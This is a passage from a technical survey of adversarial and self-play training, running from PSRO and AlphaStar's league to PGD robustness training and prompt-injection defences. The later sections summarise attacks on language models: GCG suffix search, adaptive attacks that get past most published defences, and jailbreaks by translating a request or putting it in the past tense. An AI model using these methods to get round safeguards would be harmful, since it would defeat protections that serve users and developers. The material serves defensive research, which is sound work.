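A policy is less likely to cycle if it has to do well against many opponents at once. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the simplest method. Each player repeats two steps:

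1. Find the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices.
2. Add that response to its own list of past choices.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each player's list of moves starts with rock. Each player then adds paper, because it beats rock. Paper is again the best response to an opponent that has played rock and paper equally often, since it wins half the games and draws the rest. Each list now contains rock once and paper twice. The exploitability of a player that picks at random from its list has fallen from 1 to ½ and then to ⅓. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, as players keep adding best responses in this way, exploitability goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Convergence can be slow, and with neural networks each best response takes a training run and is only approximate.

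Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully:

1. Play every policy in one player's pool against every policy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
2. Solve this table as a small game, for example for its Nash equilibrium, which gives a probability for each policy.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
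4. Add the new policies to the pools and repeat.

If both pools start with rock, the first new policy is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability, and no new policy can beat it. If the best responses are exact, the procedure ends at an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game, but it may have to add every policy first. Growing both pools from one policy to ten takes 18 training runs and games between 100 pairs of policies.

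In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used a larger population, called a league, to train AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The league trained 12 agents at the same time in different roles:

- The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to be strong against everyone. They played against current main agents and stored versions of the whole league.
- The three main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents to expose their weaknesses.
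- The six league exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that it couldn't handle.

The league regularly stored copies of its agents as future opponents. Exploiters often restarted from a policy trained on human games, so that they would look for new weaknesses. Each agent played more matches against opponents that it often lost to. If opponents are weighted by $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the agent's win rate against them, the agent is 25 times as likely to face an opponent that it beats half the time as one that it beats 90% of the time.

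The main exploiters in effect made an exploitability test part of training. This took a lot of computation. Each agent used 32 of Google's machine-learning chips for 44 days, which for 12 agents comes to about 46 years on one chip.

Evidence for opponent pools with language models is still limited. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model performs PSRO's third step by writing a program that plays well against the current mixture. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the best version had an exploitability of 25.2, compared with 67.2 and 45.8 for two language-model agents. With an uncertainty of ±20.3, the advantage over the better of the two agents is unclear. According to the paper, showing the model only one opponent can lead to a program that beats that opponent but loses to others.

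*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained eight language models by having them compete on mathematics problems. No model dominated, and about 41% of contests were draws. Four ways of choosing opponents gave scores between 0.861 and 0.878, compared with 0.857 for training a single model. Gradually increasing the share of hard opponents gave the best score, and concentrating on very hard ones gave the worst. But the default method ran for eight iterations while the other three ran for two, so these scores don't establish which method is best. The comparison with a single model also doesn't show whether several opponents are better than one.

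OpenAI has used a population on a much larger scale, with as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against a varied group of task policies that learn at the same time, so that it doesn't adapt only to the quirks of one model. An invalid attack earns no reward, and the task policies are rewarded for completing their original task as well as for resisting attacks. The attacker also succeeded against models and in environments outside its training. Its tools and the range of training environments contributed to this success, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the population.

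An archive of old failures offers some of the same protection with less computation. Oj and colleagues add every failure they find to a test set, and each new algorithm has to pass the whole set. If the number of possible inputs is finite and the search always finds an algorithm that passes, the process must eventually cover every input. That could take an astronomical number of rounds, and there is no guarantee that a neural network will retain old successes. A replay buffer uses the same idea but doesn't require a perfect score.

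### One network or two

Sharing one network between the two players saves memory, because two complete networks need roughly twice as much for weights and training. Liu and colleagues report that self-play with one network needed no more GPU memory than training the task policy alone against fixed attacks, but took 44% to 48% longer.

Adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen network, give each player its own parameters with little extra memory. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, one copy of the largest model took up 72 GB, while the two adapters and their optimiser added about 0.5 GB. At that rate, 20 stored opponents would need no more than about 5 GB, so adapters also make it more practical to keep a population of opponents.

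Players that share a network can interfere with each other, because an update for one also changes the other. As an extreme example, suppose both players in the xy game control the same number $\theta$, so $x=y=\theta$. The first player's update is $-\eta\theta$ and the second's is $+\eta\theta$, so they cancel and $\theta$ stays at its starting value. Players that share a language model interfere less, because different prompts produce different behaviour from the same weights.

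La Malfa and colleagues find in a numerical analysis that the players' gradients conflict when a single model learns both roles. They prove that separate adapters prevent one player's update from changing the other's parameters. This doesn't imply that training converges, because the players still affect each other through the data. For example, a better attacker gives the task policy harder prompts.

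Separate parameters also give developers more control over relative learning speed, which the two-timescale rule requires. In two of La Malfa and colleagues' three main setups, the attacker's learning rate was three times the task policy's. Developers can also freeze one player or restore an earlier version of it without affecting the other.

With a shared network, developers can only change how much each role contributes to the update. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a single coefficient to weight the task-setting role's loss against the task-solving role's loss. In RARO's poetry task, giving the policy one third, two thirds or four fifths of the total weight produced validation scores of 66.2, 68.8 and 64.0, so the weighting mattered only moderately. Liu and colleagues also found it critical to normalise advantages separately for each role, because the two roles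 receive opposite rewards.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour shared or separate networks. RARO was slightly more accurate with a shared network, but the difference could be due to chance. Sharing may help when both roles need the same skill, such as judging whether a mathematical argument is sound. It is less attractive when the adversary's skill is dangerous, as Paulus and colleagues argue.

### Matching repairs to symptoms

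The table lists the main repairs and the kind of support each has. "Ablation" means that researchers compared training with and without the repair, and "customary" means that developers use it without such a test:

| Symptom | Test | Repair | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Play saved versions against each other | Let one player learn much faster | Proved for finite games, on average over the run |
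| Cycling | Play saved versions against each other | Replay old answers | Ablation in RARO |
| Cycling | Train a fresh opponent | Train against a population | Proved for finite zero-sum games with exact best responses; customary for language models |
| One side dominating | Record the share of groups with unequal rewards | Pause updates to the stronger player | Customary |
| One side dominating | Record the share of groups with unequal rewards | Weaken attacks when the robot is close to falling | Ablation on a simulated robot |
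| Mode collapse | Count strategies as well as wordings | Co-train the opponent instead of keeping it fixed | Ablation in Self-RedTeam |
| Mode collapse | Count strategies as well as wordings | Reward new strategies | Customary |
| Useless equilibrium | Measure helpfulness as well as safety | Add harmless requests and reward useful answers | Customary |
| Useless equilibrium | Check that the attacker's tasks are possible | Reward the attacker for regret instead of failure | Ablation in PAIRED's mazes |
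| Both sides exploiting the source of reward | Compare with known answers or a second judge | Give other rewards only to answers that pass an external check | Ablation in VARL |
| Both sides exploiting the source of reward | Compare with known answers or a second judge | Limit the length of critiques | Ablation in preliminary debate runs |

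## How does a learned adversary compare with adversarial robustness training?

Many failures of co-training arise because the adversary is a model that has to learn. Adversarial robustness training uses a search procedure instead of a second model. The search finds the most harmful change it can make to each training example within a fixed limit, and the task policy trains on the changed example. The search starts afresh each time, so it can't lose the ability to find an old attack, but it never tests changes beyond the limit.

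### Searching within a fixed limit

Changes to an image that people can't see can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what became the standard defence. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. Let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Training then solves

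$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and projected gradient descent approximates it. The search starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Each pixel moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back into it. The classifier then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. When the same image comes up again, the search restarts from a new random point.

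For example, a linear classifier with weights $(2,-1)$ predicts class A when its score is positive. The input $(0.5,0.4)$ belongs to class A and scores 0.6. The search may change each coordinate by up to 0.3 to raise the loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, so it lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. Starting from the original input for simplicity and moving each coordinate by 0.1 per step, it reaches $(0.2,0.7)$ after three steps. The score there is −0.3, so the classifier is wrong. A fourth step would go to $(0.1,0.8)$, but the projection returns it to $(0.2,0.7)$.

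A training step of size 1 adds the input to the weights, multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. This probability is 0.354 for the original input and 0.574 for the perturbed one:

| | Weights | Score on the original input | Worst score within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, −1) | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| After a step on the original input | (2.18, −0.86) | 0.75 | −0.17 |
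| After a step on the perturbed input | (2.11, −0.60) | 0.82 | 0.004 |

Only the step on the perturbed input makes the classifier correct for every perturbation within the limit. A perturbation can lower the score by at most 0.3 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and this step reduces that sum from 3 to 2.71.

For a linear classifier, the search finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, it could stop at a local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't find perturbations with much higher loss. If the search comes close to the worst case, it acts as a follower playing its best response in a zero-sum game, so the classifier can be trained with ordinary gradients.

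On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network reached 95.2% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks that could change colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It was correct on 87.3% of unmodified images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Training for robustness therefore lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about eight points, and the network still failed on most attacked images.

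Adversarial robustness training can also fail. When the perturbations came from a one-step search, they varied so little that networks overfitted to them and had no resistance to the full search. Small networks trained against the full search sometimes gave every image the same label, much as a task policy learns nothing from an overly strong attacker. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once perturbations became slightly larger than those in training.

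### Storing the search in weights

A learned attacker stores what it has discovered in its weights, so it can produce a disturbance in one pass through its network. The CIFAR-10 search takes seven gradient steps before each training step, so training requires about eight times as much computation. The difference is larger for text, where a search has to choose among discrete tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a gradient-guided search that optimises a 20-token suffix over 500 steps of 512 queries each, for a total of 256,000 queries per attack.

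However, the attacker also needs training, which has to continue as the task policy changes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that this training can become the bottleneck. The attacker may also forget attacks that no longer work against the latest policy.

Learned attackers often have no fixed limit on what they can produce. For example, an attacker that writes prompts can write anything. But developers can impose a limit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to disturb a robot's observations, and they clip the network's output to a small range around the true values. This attack doesn't change the robot's actual position, unlike the attacks with physical forces described earlier.

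The advantage of a learned attacker here is that it can plan. In a small grid world, the task policy earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. The attacker can only change the policy's observed position to a neighbouring cell. The policy is a table, so there are no neural network errors to exploit. Even so, the best attacker repeatedly leads the policy into a trap, and the policy never reaches the target.

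When the task policy is fixed, finding the best attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the policy's reward reversed. When the attacker is fixed, finding the best task policy is harder, because the latest observation is no longer enough to determine the true state. Earlier observations can help the policy infer that state, and in the grid world, a policy with memory almost eliminated the attacker's effect.

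### Learned attackers and search on the same robots

Zhang and colleagues updated the attacker and the task policy in turn, using PPO for both. They compared this with two methods that search for disturbances. One trains on disturbances found with the gradient of a value function. The other, SA-PPO, adds a smoothness penalty on the largest change in the policy's actions that any allowed disturbance can cause. For each method they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the average reward without disturbance, then under the most damaging of six kinds of attack:

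| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Value-function attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned attacker, policy with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
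| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The negative rewards mean the attacker made the robot run backwards. The learned attacker gave better protection than the smoothness penalty on two robots and worse on the other two. Combining them worked best under attack on all four, although the gain over the learned attacker alone was negligible on Walker2d. The penalty limits how much small disturbances change the network's output, while the attacker also exposes bad strategies, like the one in the grid world.

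The effect on ordinary performance varied widely. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty cut the undisturbed reward by 49%, compared with 19% for the learned attacker and 13% for the combination. On Hopper, all three methods raised it. Increasing the penalty on Hopper never gave as much protection as the learned attacker and eventually reduced the undisturbed reward to 1,436.

A policy can also become specialised to the attacker it trained with. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares policies trained against two kinds of learned attacker. Each did better against the kind it trained with, but one's performance dropped much less than the other's against the unfamiliar kind. Training against a learned attacker can therefore protect a policy from attacks it didn't see in training, but how well depends on the attacker's strength.

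### Why robustness costs ordinary performance

Part of this cost comes from robustness itself, not from how the adversary finds its disturbances. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, analyse a setting where the worst disturbance has an exact formula, so neither a poor search nor a poorly trained attacker can affect the result. With one state variable $s$, a simple case is

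$$s_{t+1}=s_t+bu_t+w_t+\delta_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's action, $b$ is the strength of its effect, $w_t$ is random noise with variance 1, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's disturbance. At every step, the controller receives a penalty of $s_t^2+u_t^2$. The attacker receives the same amount as a reward, minus a penalty of $\gamma^2\delta_t^2$ for its disturbance, so a lower $\gamma$ means a stronger attacker.

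Solving the equations for $\gamma^2=8$ gives the results below. The ordinary cost is the average per step without an attacker. The worst-case cost is the most that a disturbance can add per unit of its squared size, without random noise:

| Control strength $b$ | Controller | Ordinary cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 1 | Robust | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 2.56 | 10.56 |
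| 0.5 | Robust | 2.88 | 6.84 |

With strong control, the robust controller reduces the worst-case cost by 13% and raises the ordinary cost by only 0.7%. With control half as strong, it reduces the worst-case cost by 35% but raises the ordinary cost by 13%. The robust controller reacts more strongly to every deviation, including those caused by harmless noise, and this extra effort raises the ordinary cost more when each action has less effect.

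Lee and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds for systems with many variables. The increase in ordinary cost is at most proportional to the noise variance and to $1/\gamma^4$, and this upper bound is smaller when the controller can easily influence every direction of the state. They also prove a lower bound, which is larger when disturbances have large, lasting effects under the ordinary controller. Developers of neural networks can't calculate the trade-off this way, but the analysis helps explain why the trade-off differs so much between tasks.

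### Perturbing a language model's internal values

Text can't be changed in small steps, so continuous adversarial training instead changes embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual method. Projected gradient steps find an embedding perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely. One loss then trains the model to respond safely despite the perturbation, while a second preserves its usefulness on ordinary prompts. The search takes much less compute because the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any text.

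*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes later methods that perturb activations, the values in the model's intermediate layers. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) still searches for perturbations in embedding space, but gives more weight to the examples with the most damaging ones. It limits how far this reweighting can depart from the original data distribution.

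Adversarially trained language models can resist an elaborate optimised attack and still comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to two sources of error. The search for attacks during training may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the range of requests that people make. A better search reduces the first error but doesn't make the training prompts more representative.

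To reduce the second, Hu and colleagues generate new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt from a given response. They start from a harmful response, sample 1,000 prompts that might have led to it and keep the 16 that work best on the target model. They then apply embedding perturbations to these prompts too. The generator supplies the varied text that a search around fixed prompts lacks, but it isn't a learned adversary because it doesn't train against the task policy.

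Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that if the loss has absolute value at most $M$ and the total variation distance between generated and real prompts is at most $\epsilon$ on average, the estimated risk is within $2M\epsilon$ of the true risk. With $M=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the error is at most 0.2. However, nobody can measure $\epsilon$ directly because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown.

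This training can also damage a model's performance on ordinary prompts, because the model can lower its loss on harmful prompts by collapsing into degenerate answers. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues penalise changes in the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

### Training on attacks written in text

The simplest alternative is to collect attacks in advance and train on them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against harmful requests and prompt injections, three of which work this way. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

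Meta-SecAlign, one of the defences trained on fixed attacks, had allowed only 2% of the standard attacks on a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, but an adaptive search succeeded in 96% of cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the optimisation covers. Even this may not be enough, since another of the 12 defences, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a minimax objective and the adaptive attack still bypassed it every time.

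*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a text search to the training loop. A prompted language model, which isn't itself trained, proposes injections and revises them using a judge's scores. The task policy then trains on the best of 240 candidates. The injections can use any wording but can only appear in the part of the input marked as untrusted. Training on these attacks cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign.

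Chen and colleagues found a second problem in the DPO loss, which ties the policy to a reference model. On an input that contains an injection, the undefended reference model often follows the injection, so staying close to it preserves the weakness. SecPO instead uses the reference model's response to the same input without the injection:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{injected}})\;\longrightarrow\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

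This reduced attack success by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With both changes, an adaptive search that had 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability. The loss function may have contributed to this result along with the attacks, since it explicitly trains the model to match the undefended model's behaviour on clean inputs.

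The attacks found during training were also released. Other developers can reuse them with much less compute than training an attacker would take, but later models would then face another fixed set of attacks.

Training against a co-trained attacker can similarly have little effect on general ability. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their task policy lost at most 1.6 points on any of four tests of general ability, although it refused more harmless requests. These results can't be used to rank search against learned attackers, because the models, attacks and judges all differ.

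### New attackers in Go

Go is a favourable setting for robustness because the best programs are far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attacks. Yet earlier research had shown that a learned attacker that human amateurs easily beat could win 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture.

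*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) first examined versions of KataGo that had trained on positions from this attack. These versions never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, beat a version from December 2023 in 91% of games. It used a different trick, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

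Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games and continued to beat the earlier ones, so forgetting was not the main problem. It probably kept beating them because its training data included games from all previous rounds.

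New attackers could still beat the defended program. One trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks used variations of the same ring. People hardly notice the differences between these variations, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to the next.

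Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program, and an attacker adapted to it won 78% of their games.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all the variations, since defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Faster attack methods or populations of opponents could therefore help, but they tested neither. Their result also shows the value of testing a policy against a fresh opponent.

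### What critics leave untested

A critic that looks for flaws searches over possible objections to an answer, while an attacker searches over inputs. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss for answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\ell_c(x,y)$ is 1 when the answer fails check $c$, the two kinds of training minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\,\ell(x',y)\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max_c \ell_c(x,y)\Big].$$

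In the second expression, the prompts still come from the ordinary training distribution. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer to one prompt in 10,000. Even a perfect critic lowers the policy's average reward by only 0.0001, so training does little to correct the error. An attacker that can choose that prompt will use it every time, which raises the average loss to 1.

Training against a critic can therefore improve answers to ordinary requests, as *RLAC* did with biographies of people who weren't in its training data. It offers no assurance about inputs that someone has designed to cause failure. Robustness training can make a policy resist such inputs without correcting its ordinary mistakes, and may add to them, as it did on CIFAR-10.

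| | Robustness training by search | Learned attacker | Flaw-finding critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary produces | A changed input, embedding or activation | A disturbance, task or prompt | An objection to an answer |
| Where it keeps what it finds | Usually nowhere; each search starts afresh | In its weights | In its weights |
| Limit on the adversary | Set in advance | The rules of the environment, plus any limit that developers add | What the validator can check |
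| Main extra computation | A search for each example | Training the attacker | Training the critic and running the checks |
| Planning over many steps | Rare | Possible | Not needed to assess a finished answer |
| Effect on ordinary performance | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%; no noticeable loss with SecPO | HalfCheetah reward fell by 19%; little change in AdvGRPO's general ability | *RLAC*'s FactScore rose from 0.653 to 0.889 |
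| What it protects against | Perturbations within the limit, if the search finds the worst ones | Attacks similar to those in training | Checkable flaws in answers to ordinary prompts |
| Known gap | Rewordings and other changes outside the limit | Newly trained attackers | Rare or deliberately harmful inputs |
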